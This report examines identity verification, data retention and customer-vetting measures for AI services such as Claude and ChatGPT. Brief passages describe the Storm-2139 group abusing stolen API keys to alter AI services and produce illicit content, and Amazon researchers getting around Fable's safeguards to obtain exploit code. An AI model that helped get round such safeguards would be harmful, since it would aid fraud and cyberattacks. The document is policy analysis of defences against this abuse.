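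Anthropic sees none of the traffic to its model on Amazon Bedrock. AWS runs a copy of each model developer's software in accounts that the developer can't enter, so the developer has no access to Bedrock's logs, prompts or answers. Anthropic probably won't find out about a problem unless AWS reports it.

This makes linked accounts harder to recognise. If someone spreads a project across applications on three clouds, their activity appears as a small part of three unrelated customers' traffic. Anthropic would be best placed to link the activity, but only if it could see all of it.

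### What each cloud platform keeps

For a short time, Anthropic could see Fable traffic on Bedrock. In June 2026, customers could use Fable 5 there only if they let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the requirement, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. AWS has since taken over the reviewing, and its *Data retention* says that it no longer shares content with model developers. This gives Bedrock customers some privacy but prevents Anthropic from monitoring use across platforms.

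The terms now vary a lot between platforms and between models on the same platform:

| Platform and model | Kept for abuse checks | Who may read it | Way to avoid retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing, except suspected child sexual abuse material | AWS, for that material | None needed |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Everything, up to 30 days | AWS staff, if flagged | Temporary exemption for eligible customers |
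| Google, most Gemini models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google staff | Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default |
| Google, Claude Fable and Mythos | Everything, up to 30 days | Google staff, if flagged; Anthropic also analyses the data | Exemption with the developer's approval |
| Azure, OpenAI models | A sample of suspicious requests | Microsoft staff | Exemption for approved customers |
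| Azure, Claude Fable | Everything, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Temporary exemption for eligible customers |

Google applies stricter monitoring to models it classes as "Advanced AI", including every version of Claude Mythos and Fable and several OpenAI model families. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says that both Google and the model's developer run automated tools over the logs. Customers must share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic. The governing contract, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, allows Google to keep the data for up to 60 days, while the documentation gives a limit of 30 days.

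Most of Google's own Gemini models remain under the lighter rules, so a customer who dislikes logging has a reason to choose Gemini over Claude, though Google may not have intended this. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires 30 days' retention for Fable and Mythos on every platform.

On Azure, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, and OpenAI can't see the prompts. Customers can apply to stop the storage and human review of their data, but only if they have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. A start-up may therefore get less privacy than a bank with the same confidentiality problem. Automated checks continue without human review, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate.

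Claude on Azure, by contrast, is a service that Anthropic runs. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Azure's servers, while the others, including Fable and Mythos, run on Anthropic's. Even on Azure's servers, Anthropic can review the content its safety systems flag, so it can investigate misuse directly, which it can't do on Bedrock.

Some European companies can't accept this arrangement. When Claude became generally available on Azure, customers could limit processing to the United States but not to Europe, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). It quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, doesn't allow Claude through Azure for this reason. Anthropic's instructions still list only the global and American options. Microsoft does offer European processing for OpenAI's models, which gives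 OpenAI an advantage with these customers that is unrelated to the quality of its models.

Anthropic is trying to reduce the conflict through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it designed with more than 100 customers. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for serious misuse and stolen credentials over a rolling period and send warnings to the customer's staff.

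This should work well for a bank that fears a dishonest employee or a stolen key. It would be useless against a front company, because the people who received the warning would be the people misusing the model, so eligibility checks matter a great deal. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on all traffic and can withdraw the arrangement. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without any retention, and on Bedrock they can do so until the end of 2026. Until then, neither Anthropic nor AWS can look back over those customers' requests for a pattern of misuse.

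### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to produce illicit content with Azure's OpenAI service. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Programmers sometimes publish a key by accident, for example by leaving it in code they share.

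Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139, and its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the members into three kinds. Creators built tools for abusing AI services. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several price levels. Users made the prohibited content, much of it sexual imagery of celebrities who hadn't consented. The group also altered what the services would do and resold access to them, along with detailed instructions for producing harmful and illicit content. An anonymous tipster told Microsoft's lawyers that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users, but Microsoft doesn't say whether it confirmed the number.

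Vetting the real customers couldn't have stopped this, because the requests appeared to come from a legitimate business, as in the ShinyHunters attacks. Vetting might even have helped the thieves, since a trusted customer is likely to have higher limits. If the customer had obtained an exemption from human review, the thieves would have benefited from that too.

In its amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that one defendant also had what appeared to be stolen Google keys. A Google investigator looking at the accounts those keys belonged to would have had the same trouble telling the thief from the owner.

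Better credentials address this problem more directly than better identity checks do. Anthropic tells customers who use Mythos through Azure to log in with tokens from Microsoft's identity system instead of API keys. These tokens typically expire after an hour, so one left in public code would usually be useless by the time a thief found it. But the customer's other Claude models still accept API keys, and expiring tokens do little to stop an intruder who is already inside the customer's systems and can request new ones.

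Microsoft sued in December 2024, about five months after it discovered the abuse. It didn't yet know who the defendants were, so it filed against ten "John Does" in a federal court in Virginia. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. After the court unsealed the filings in January, members of the group speculated about who the defendants were and blamed one another. Some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers to inform on other members. Others published the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs.

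By February 2025, Microsoft had named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in several countries.

The lawsuit took away the members' shared infrastructure and made them distrust each other. A ban on the stolen keys would have done neither, because the business could have continued with new keys and its members would have stayed anonymous. It is less clear whether the lawsuit reduced the abuse for long. Microsoft describes the members' reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent, but gives no figures for stolen-key abuse before and after the seizure. It had announced no arrests or damages by then, and defendants in Iran have little reason to fear an American civil court.

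### Companies owned from unsupported regions

Sometimes the customer is a real company using its own account, but the developer objects to its owner. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies were using it through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore excluded organisations that are subject to control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such regions.

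Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 80% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 70% of a software firm in London. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shanghai company 56% of the London firm, so the firm can't use Claude. If the Singapore company's stake were 60%, the same calculation would give 48%, but the Shanghai company would still control the London firm through the holding company. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to calculate indirect ownership. The method probably makes no difference here, because the 50% test is only one example of the broader rule about control.

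A smaller stake is harder to judge. If the Shanghai company owned 40% of the London firm directly and could appoint its chief executive, the firm would pass the 50% test but might well count as controlled from China. Anthropic would have to read the shareholders' agreement to find out.

None of this shows up in an ordinary identity check. The London firm has a British address, a British bank card and perhaps a director with a genuine British passport. To find out who owns it, the provider needs ownership records for every layer, and companies in some countries don't have to publish them.

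Anthropic argues that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services even if their staff would rather not. That is a reason to exclude them without waiting for evidence of misuse. Excluding them also means that the London firm's employees lose access because of something they didn't choose and can't change.

The rule could affect hundreds of millions in revenue for Anthropic, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), which called it the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company. The Decoder cited a Financial Times report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be among the companies affected.

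The rule works best against companies that buy openly under their own names. The distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba used fraudulent accounts and began more than six months after the rule was announced. The rule gave Anthropic clearer grounds for banning such accounts but didn't help it find them.

### Four ways to know a customer's customer

Banks face a similar difficulty in correspondent banking, where one bank moves money for another bank's customers. An AI developer or cloud platform has roughly four ways to deal with it.

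The simplest method is to pass duties down by contract. Google requires its resellers to include obligations equivalent to its Advanced AI terms in their customer contracts, and to give Google the right to enforce them. Those terms make customers accept storage and review of their data. They don't require resellers to check customers' identities, though a contract could. The developer learns little more about users this way, because the intermediary holds any identity records. The method creates legal work and liability, which large resellers can absorb more easily than small ones. Its main weakness is that the intermediary earns money from the customers it is supposed to reject.

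An intermediary can also attach a pseudonymous identifier to each user's requests. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* lets an application register its customers with details such as their country, sign-up date and a hash of their email address. A hash is a code that a program computes from text. If two applications compute it in the same way, the same address gives the same code, so Anthropic could notice that they share a customer without receiving the address. This protection is weaker than anonymity, because anyone who already has a list of addresses can compute their hashes and look for matches. Companies that buy resold access have a separate type of profile.

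A made-up example shows how much these identifiers can help. An application has 10,000 users who each send 20 requests a day, except for one misuser, who sends 50. Classifiers catch 2% of the misuser's requests and wrongly flag one in 1,000 of everyone else's. That makes about 200 false alarms and one correct flag a day, and without identifiers the provider can't tell which flags belong to the same user. With identifiers, it can count a week's flags for each user, which average seven for the misuser and 0.14 for an honest user. If the provider investigates anyone with at least four, it has about a 92% chance of catching the misuser and will usually investigate no honest users. In practice some honest users would reach four, because certain kinds of work tend to trigger false alarms repeatedly.

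Identifiers might even have helped against Storm-2139. If an application labels every request with a user identifier, and requests made with its key start arriving without labels, something is probably wrong.

The method still relies on the intermediary's honesty, since all the details are optional and Anthropic's *User Profiles* says that Anthropic doesn't verify them. It also creates a competition problem, because Anthropic sells its own applications. A company that registers all its customers tells a potential rival how many it has, where they are and how heavily they use the product.

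An auditor could check an intermediary's reports by examining a sample of customer files and trying to open accounts under false pretences. If 2% of the intermediary's customers are fraudulent and the auditor can recognise them, a random sample of 150 files has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one customer in 10,000 is dangerous, the chance falls to 1.5%. Audits are therefore good at finding careless intermediaries but likely to miss rare, dangerous users. The loss of privacy is moderate, because an independent auditor sees some records but the developer needn't see any. The effect on competition is a bigger problem, because a $50,000 audit would cost a reseller with $1 million in revenue 5% of that revenue, compared with 0.005% for a reseller with $1 billion.

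The developer can also check the user directly. Anthropic lets an application send a customer a link to its verification portal, and the customer's profile then shows whether special access, for example for cybersecurity, is approved, rejected or pending. Anthropic doesn't have to trust the intermediary's checks, and a small application doesn't have to build its own. But Anthropic learns the real identity of someone who may never have chosen to deal with it, and can connect that identity to their requests. It also gains a direct relationship with another company's customers.

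Checking every user directly would be excessive for an application that corrects grammar. Contracts and pseudonymous identifiers seem adequate for most uses, with direct checks for the few capabilities that one undetected user could use to do great harm. Audits would be most useful for large resellers, which can afford them and could misjudge the most customers.

### Proposals for compute providers

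Governments could make some of these checks compulsory. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to identify customers who might be training the most advanced models, keep records and report high-risk customers. These requirements would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time, so that ordinary cloud customers wouldn't be checked. One advantage of regulating rented computing is that the provider can cut it off at any time, whereas a chip is hard to recall once sold.

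In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule for American cloud companies. They would have to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The duty to check identities came from a 2021 executive order about foreign hackers who rent American servers. The reporting duty came from the October 2023 executive order on AI, which Ansari lists as revoked. The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finalized the rule.

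Even if the rule had been finalized, it would not have solved most of the problems in this section. It covered services that let customers run software of their choice, and a service that answers questions sent to Claude or GPT doesn't obviously qualify. The rule might have affected relay operators who rent American servers, since many of them are foreign customers. But it wouldn't have identified who buys access from them or who uses a key stolen from an American company.

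Extending such rules to hosted models would be difficult. Ansari notes that a training run normally has a large, identifiable customer and lasts a long time, whereas requests to a finished model are small, very numerous and often generated by software. Monitoring each request also reveals much more about people than recording who rented a data centre. Egan and Heim's scheme uses a computing-power threshold to exempt ordinary customers, but such a threshold would also exempt a person who needs only 40 dangerous answers.

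## Identity checks on Claude and ChatGPT users

OpenAI and Anthropic already check the identities of some of their users, although no general US law requires it. OpenAI introduced checks in April 2025 for organisations that build on its models, and Anthropic introduced them for some Claude users a year later. OpenAI also estimates the ages of ChatGPT users and asks some for proof of age. Both companies use Persona, a San Francisco firm whose software compares a selfie with the photo on a government document.

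| | OpenAI's check on API users | Anthropic's check on Claude users | OpenAI's age check on ChatGPT users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the company asks | Developers who want certain models or features | Users of some capabilities, and users whose activity looks fraudulent or abusive | Adults whom OpenAI takes for minors, and users in places that require a check, such as Italy |
| What they provide | Government ID and sometimes a selfie; official records for a business | Government ID and sometimes a selfie; registration details for an organisation | A selfie, a government ID or both |
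| Who holds the images | Not given | Persona | Persona |
| For how long | Not given | Not given | Up to seven days |
| Who can avoid the check | Developers content with the access they have | Users who never receive a prompt | Adults who accept the teenage version, unless the law requires a check |

### OpenAI's limit on reusing an ID

At first, OpenAI let one government ID verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under its *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and may block people who try to verify more.

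This makes verified accounts more expensive to collect. Under the 90-day rule, each recruited person could verify about four organisations a year, so a supplier to relay services that wanted 1,000 newly verified organisations a year needed 250 people, whereas now it needs 1,000. But the limit also affects honest people who run several organisations, as a developer complained in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a forum post from the launch. A permanent limit also requires some kind of permanent record, because OpenAI or Persona has to recognise a previously used ID even if the picture has been deleted.

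Passing OpenAI's identity check doesn't guarantee access to its models, so users can hand over an ID and get nothing for it. One user complained in the forum post *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that they passed Persona's check but got neither the models nor a second try. OpenAI says verification is only one part of eligibility. Its staff can't manually override a result, and it won't give further details about a decision. Developers who fail keep their existing access.

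### How far Anthropic's checks extend

When the Claude checks began in April 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said they applied to "a small number of cases" that showed signs of fraud or abuse, according to Business Today (2026). In June, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar described them as part of the appeals process, for a "small subset" of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned. TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026) reported that Anthropic wouldn't say how many users that meant.

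Anthropic's written terms allow it to check far more than a small subset of users. Under its *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to verify themselves to reach certain capabilities, or as part of "routine platform integrity checks". By November, Anthropic had added checks on organisations, which must give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic may check only a small subset of users today, but the terms do not commit it to keeping that subset small.

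Anthropic's new privacy policy took effect on July 8, 2026. It lets the company collect an image of the user's ID and the information on it, a photo or video of the user, a template of their facial geometry, and the result of the check. The policy covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, while business plans and the developer platform have separate terms. Businesses can still face checks under the new requirements for organisations.

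Persona keeps the ID and selfie on its own systems. Anthropic's staff can look at them there, for example to review an appeal, but the company says it doesn't copy them. Anthropic decides how long Persona can keep the images but hasn't published the period, and a spokesperson didn't immediately answer when TechCrunch asked. In August, Anthropic also allowed Persona to use the data to improve its fraud prevention. By November, the permitted uses were verification and "fraud prevention", which could easily include those improvements.

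### Guessing ages on ChatGPT

OpenAI uses software to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, so most adults never have to verify their age. The estimate is based on signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. If the user may be under 18, OpenAI moves the account to a version for teenagers, which restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. An adult moved by mistake can verify their age through Persona. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction.

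Some adults have ended up in the teenage version of ChatGPT, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported, but they can keep using it without proving their age. In Italy, however, OpenAI deactivates accounts whose owners miss a deadline for verifying their age, and the owners can recover them through a check run by the payment company Stripe, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*.

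The seven-day promise covers age checks and may not apply to OpenAI's other checks. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), researchers who examined Persona's code asked why it contained a three-year cap on keeping biometric data when OpenAI had stated one year. The cap may be the longest period that any customer can choose, since Persona says its customers control deletion. Even so, a developer who has read about the seven-day promise could wrongly assume that it covers their own selfie, which might be kept for a year, about fifty times as long.

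### What a passed check proves

A successful identity check shows that someone's face matched a genuine-looking document, but not what that person intends, who will use the account afterwards or whether a relay supplier paid them to pass.

Passing an ID check is still some evidence that a user is honest, but the evidence is weaker the more easily abusers can pass. Suppose half of the accounts that Anthropic asks for ID are abusive, and 90% of honest users pass. If 30% of abusers pass, a quarter of the accounts that get through are abusive. If abusers can hire people to verify for them and 80% pass, the share is 47%, barely below the original half.

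Failing the check also becomes weaker evidence of abuse as more abusers pass. If 30% of abusers pass, about one in eight of the accounts that fail belong to honest users. That rises to one in three if 80% pass. When a provider bans everyone who fails, a larger share of the users it bans will be honest as abusers get better at hiring other people's identities, even if its software is as accurate as before.

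The check can also confirm only what the document shows. A driver's licence gives a name and a date of birth, which is enough to enforce an age limit, but it doesn't prove nationality, because foreign residents can get one too. In June 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic sort its users by nationality, and many of these documents are not enough for that.

### The order barring foreign nationals

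Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, it received an export control directive forbidding any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing them. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

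The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this order followed no transparent process.

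On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

To get Fable back, Anthropic trained a new classifier rather than learning to check nationality. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Restricting who could use Fable was an odd remedy, because the government's complaint was about what Fable would answer. An American could have used the same technique, and a foreign attacker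 could have used a relay or a stolen American key.

### Why Anthropic couldn't sort its users

An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. A rule based on location would have admitted a German engineer in Texas and excluded an American student in Berlin.

Identity checks wouldn't have solved the problem even if every user had passed one, because Anthropic accepts driver's licences, which usually don't show citizenship. A US passport would show that someone is American, but many Americans don't have one, and a foreign passport doesn't rule out US citizenship. Anthropic would have had to decide what other evidence to accept, such as birth certificates, which Persona's process isn't designed to handle.

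Business users would have been even harder to check, because a company's software typically sends requests with the company's key and Anthropic doesn't know which employee is behind them. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, warned that such a restriction could affect customers' foreign employees and contractors, as well as internal tools and software agents that pass requests to the model automatically. Each customer would have had to work out which of its staff were restricted, then rebuild its tools to keep them out. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government over its Canadian teams' loss of access.

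If Anthropic had tried to readmit 10 million Americans and software could settle 98% of the cases, 200,000 people with blurred photos, changed names or unusual documents would remain. At ten minutes per case, 500 trained reviewers would need about 67 hours, or more than eight working days. Anthropic could not have finished the checks in 90 minutes, but a month might have been enough for users who were willing to send their documents.

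Mythos was easier to restore because Anthropic already had a short list of the organisations using it, and the government could approve them individually. A provider can act quickly on a fact about its users only if it has already recorded that fact, which is practical for a few dozen or a few hundred customers who have been vetted anyway.

For a general chatbot, the risks of recording every user's nationality just in case would outweigh the benefits. The company would hold sensitive information about millions of people, and the next order might concern their employers or places of residence instead. Nationality rules also exclude people whose work the country depends on. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted the order would push Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies to go home.

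Anthropic published its revised privacy policy on June 8, four days before the order, so the dates don't support HSF Kramer's suggestion that it changed the policy during the shutdown to collect nationality data. Anthropic updated its description of identity checks on June 17, after the order, but Shihipar said this was unrelated to Fable or Mythos.

### Leaks of identity documents

The most obvious danger of collecting IDs is that they can leak. In 2025, an intruder seeking a ransom got into the systems of 5CA, a customer service contractor for the chat platform Discord, and may have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about age, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). Some of these users were presumably right to dispute the decision about their age.

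Discord cut off its contractor 5CA's access, notified the authorities and emphasised that the breach was 5CA's, not its own. That distinction matters for assigning blame, but it doesn't help people whose passport photos were stolen.

Anthropic also uses ID images in appeals. Its arrangement seems safer than Discord's, because its reviewers look at the images on Persona's system instead of storing another copy among support messages. OpenAI said that a breach at its analytics supplier Mixpanel affected no government IDs, which may be partly because OpenAI keeps IDs separate from other data. But these arrangements concentrate documents at Persona, which serves OpenAI, Anthropic, Roblox and many others, so a serious breach there could be much larger than Discord's.

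In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files open to anyone on the internet. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reported that the files contained code for Persona's web pages and that this code listed 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that connected a person with terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the code was already on every user's device and that clients don't need all of the checks. Harris (2026), in *Post-incident review*, Persona's account of the incident, reported that the company had taken the site down within an hour of learning about the problem and that no customer data had leaked.

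Persona is right that this wasn't comparable to Discord's breach. How much an "identity check" can include is more worrying. Anthropic says it asks for the minimum information needed to verify someone, but users can't tell from Anthropic's description which of the 269 checks Persona runs on them. Anthropic would lose little by publishing a list of those it uses, and doing so would address the most reasonable complaint.

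Some users object to Persona because one of its investors is Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded and which has also invested in Anthropic. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, answered that Thiel has no role in the company's operations, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*.

### Names attached to conversations

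People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and an identity check makes it easier to discover who asked. If a user deletes a Claude conversation, Anthropic normally removes it from its systems within 30 days. But if Anthropic's automated systems flag the conversation as a violation, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Some of these flags are false positives. If a novelist's murder scene triggers a classifier, Anthropic could keep the scene for up to two years, attached to an account with a verified name.

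How much privacy a user loses in an identity check depends on what Anthropic already knew. Most subscribers have paid with a bank card in their name, so the check mainly adds a face and a document number. Someone who uses the free version under a pseudonym loses much more, because the check also reveals their real name.

In July, Anthropic also changed its terms on disclosure to the authorities. According to ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new policies, the old one already let Anthropic give personal data to government regulators on request or "to assist in investigations". The new one names law enforcement and allows disclosure when Anthropic believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to obey the law, prevent serious harm, deal with illegal activity or enforce its own terms.

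The old terms were about as broad as the new ones, which some users treated as a betrayal. The new terms are slightly stricter in one way, because they refer to an "enforceable" government request where the old ones referred to any request. The value of the data has changed more, since an investigator who obtains an account's records may now be able to get a copy of the user's passport as well. Anthropic's support page promises that verification data goes to outsiders only in response to valid legal process. The policy's general wording is looser, so Anthropic should put the stronger promise there too. Even then, the US government could demand the data from Persona directly, as TechCrunch points out.

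### People who refuse or can't pass

ID checks may discourage honest people from using AI, but the evidence so far is mostly complaints. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who threatened to cancel a subscription if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Biometric Update describes a Reddit discussion in which nearly everybody opposed Anthropic's new policy. People who post about a policy aren't typical users, and many who threaten to cancel never do.

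Better evidence would be the share of users who give up when asked to verify their identity, ideally compared with similar users who were never asked. Verified users might also stay but stop asking about depression or an abusive partner, which would be harder to measure. Neither company appears to have published anything on this.

Other people are willing to verify but can't. Both companies reject expired documents, temporary paper IDs and digital driver's licences. A person whose wallet has been stolen may have to wait weeks for a new card, and a refugee may have no valid document at all. OpenAI helps immigrants by accepting residence permits and work authorisation cards, but only those from countries it supports. Users also need the right equipment. In August a webcam was enough for Claude's check, but by November Anthropic was telling users to have a phone with a camera.

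The consequences of failing a check vary widely. An adult who can't prove their age usually gets the teenage version of ChatGPT, and a developer keeps access to the models they already had, but a Claude user whose account Anthropic has flagged could lose it altogether. The companies should be most flexible about which documents they accept when failing has the worst consequences, for example by letting a long-standing business customer prove its identity through company records or a video call.

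### Recognising a person without knowing their name

A provider can keep a banned user out without knowing their name, as long as it can recognise them when they try to open another account. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, Harvard and Oxford, propose a way to do this in *Personhood credentials* (2024).

A personhood credential is a digital credential that lets someone show a website that they are a real person without revealing which person. It has two main requirements. An issuer, such as a government office, gives each person at most one credential. The holder's activity must also be unlinkable, meaning nobody can connect what they do on different services, even if the services and the issuer compare records.

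Suppose a woman called Maria wants to use Claude and ChatGPT, and both accept such credentials. One version would work like this:

1. Maria shows her passport to the issuer. Her phone generates a secret number, *s*, and gives the issuer a public code derived from it. The issuer adds the code to a list of valid credentials. It knows that Maria has a credential, but it never sees *s*.
2. When she signs up for Claude, her phone calculates a pseudonym, *H*(*s*, "Anthropic"). *H* is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so Anthropic can't work out *s* from the pseudonym.
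3. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that the pseudonym comes from a secret number whose public code is on the issuer's list. Anthropic learns that the pseudonym belongs to somebody with a valid credential, but not which code on the list is theirs.
4. When she signs up for ChatGPT, the phone calculates *H*(*s*, "OpenAI"). This looks completely unrelated to the first pseudonym, so the two companies can't discover that they share a customer.
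5. If Anthropic bans Maria and she tries to open a new account, her phone produces the same pseudonym as before, and Anthropic can turn her away.

This would do the same job as OpenAI's rule of one account per ID, with much less information:

| | Current identity check | Personhood credential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the company checking the document learn the user's name? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it learn which AI service they use? | Yes | No |
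| Can the AI company find out their name? | Usually | Not from the credential |
| Can the AI company recognise them after a ban? | Yes, if it keeps a record | Yes |
| Can two AI companies tell that they share a user? | Yes, by comparing names | Not from the credential |

OpenAI's age check already gives users some privacy, since Persona sees the identity document and OpenAI doesn't. But Persona still learns that the person uses ChatGPT, and OpenAI may receive a full date of birth when it only needs to know whether the user is over 18.

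The table includes the words "not from the credential" because Maria may still reveal her name by paying with a card or asking Claude to improve her CV. Providers would be unable to give investigators the name of a user who had planned an attack. That drawback seems acceptable for ordinary chatbot use, but a company might reasonably insist on names for its most dangerous capabilities.

An issuer could use similar mathematics to certify other facts, such as being over 18 or holding US citizenship. If every American had had such a credential in June 2026, Anthropic could have readmitted them to Fable within minutes without learning who they were. But somebody would first have had to check millions of people's documents. The two companies still reject digital driver's licences, so they aren't ready for this kind of credential either.

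### Lent and sold credentials

A valid proof shows that somebody used Maria's secret number, but not that it was Maria. She might lend her phone to a friend, sell the credential to a relay service, or let an AI agent use it. Adler and colleagues recognise that people could transfer credentials, and the mathematics of the proof can't prevent it.

The limit of one per person does make the trade more expensive to expand, because a relay that wants 1,000 Claude accounts needs credentials from 1,000 people. As with recruited identities, though, the extra cost hardly affects an attacker who needs only one account.

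The privacy protections also make selling easier. Maria could sell the use of one credential at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none of them could see that the others had the same customer. If Anthropic banned the buyer, it couldn't give OpenAI a pseudonym that OpenAI would recognise. Nobody could trace a crime back to Maria through the credential. Relay suppliers recruit poor people, who currently risk becoming the first suspects. The privacy protections would shield them from that risk, but would also remove one of their main reasons to refuse to sell.

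An issuer could make transfers harder by locking the secret number inside a phone's security chip, although the seller could still hand over the phone. The issuer could also make credentials expire every year and give each returning person a new secret number. A buyer would then lose access unless the seller cooperated again. But Maria's new number would produce new pseudonyms, so the services that had banned her would not recognise her. If the issuer let her keep the old number to make the bans last, anyone who had bought or stolen it could keep using it too.

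## Trusted access for security and biology researchers

Identity checks are easier to accept when users get something in return. OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted-access programs for security researchers. Once researchers verify their identity, the models help with work they would otherwise refuse, such as testing whether a software flaw is exploitable. Both companies also have programs for biologists.

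### From one ID check to Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable model for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company's monitoring software rerouted high-risk requests to an older model, GPT-5.2. Individuals who passed an automated identity check had their requests rerouted less often. OpenAI also had an invitation-only program for researchers who wanted an even more permissive model.

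In April, OpenAI added tiers and gave the highest ones access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a specially trained model. It refused fewer requests and could analyse a compiled program without its source code, which helps defenders examine malware. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published more exact figures since.

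GPT-5.5-Cyber followed, and on August 10 OpenAI reorganised the program, now called Daybreak, into two levels above standard access. By late 2026 they worked like this:

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who qualifies | Everyone | Approved adults and organisations doing authorized defensive work | Approved organisations |
| What OpenAI checks | Nothing extra | Individuals: ID, paid plan and hardware key. Organisations: who they are and what they plan to do | The same questions, with stronger verification |
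| What the models help with | Reviewing and patching code | Analysing malware, ranking flaws by urgency, responding to break-ins | Developing exploits, penetration testing |
| Models with fewer refusals | None | Several, up to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Those, the newer GPT-6.2 models and the specialised Cyber models |

Red approval doesn't cover GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, which requires a separate approval. OpenAI accepts requests to the model only from internet addresses that the organisation has listed in advance.

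OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models at each access level complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under standard access and 2.0% under Blue. Under Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber complied with 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%. Blue barely raises compliance on this test because OpenAI reserves such work for Red. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for everyday defensive tasks, so the benefit to most members is unclear.

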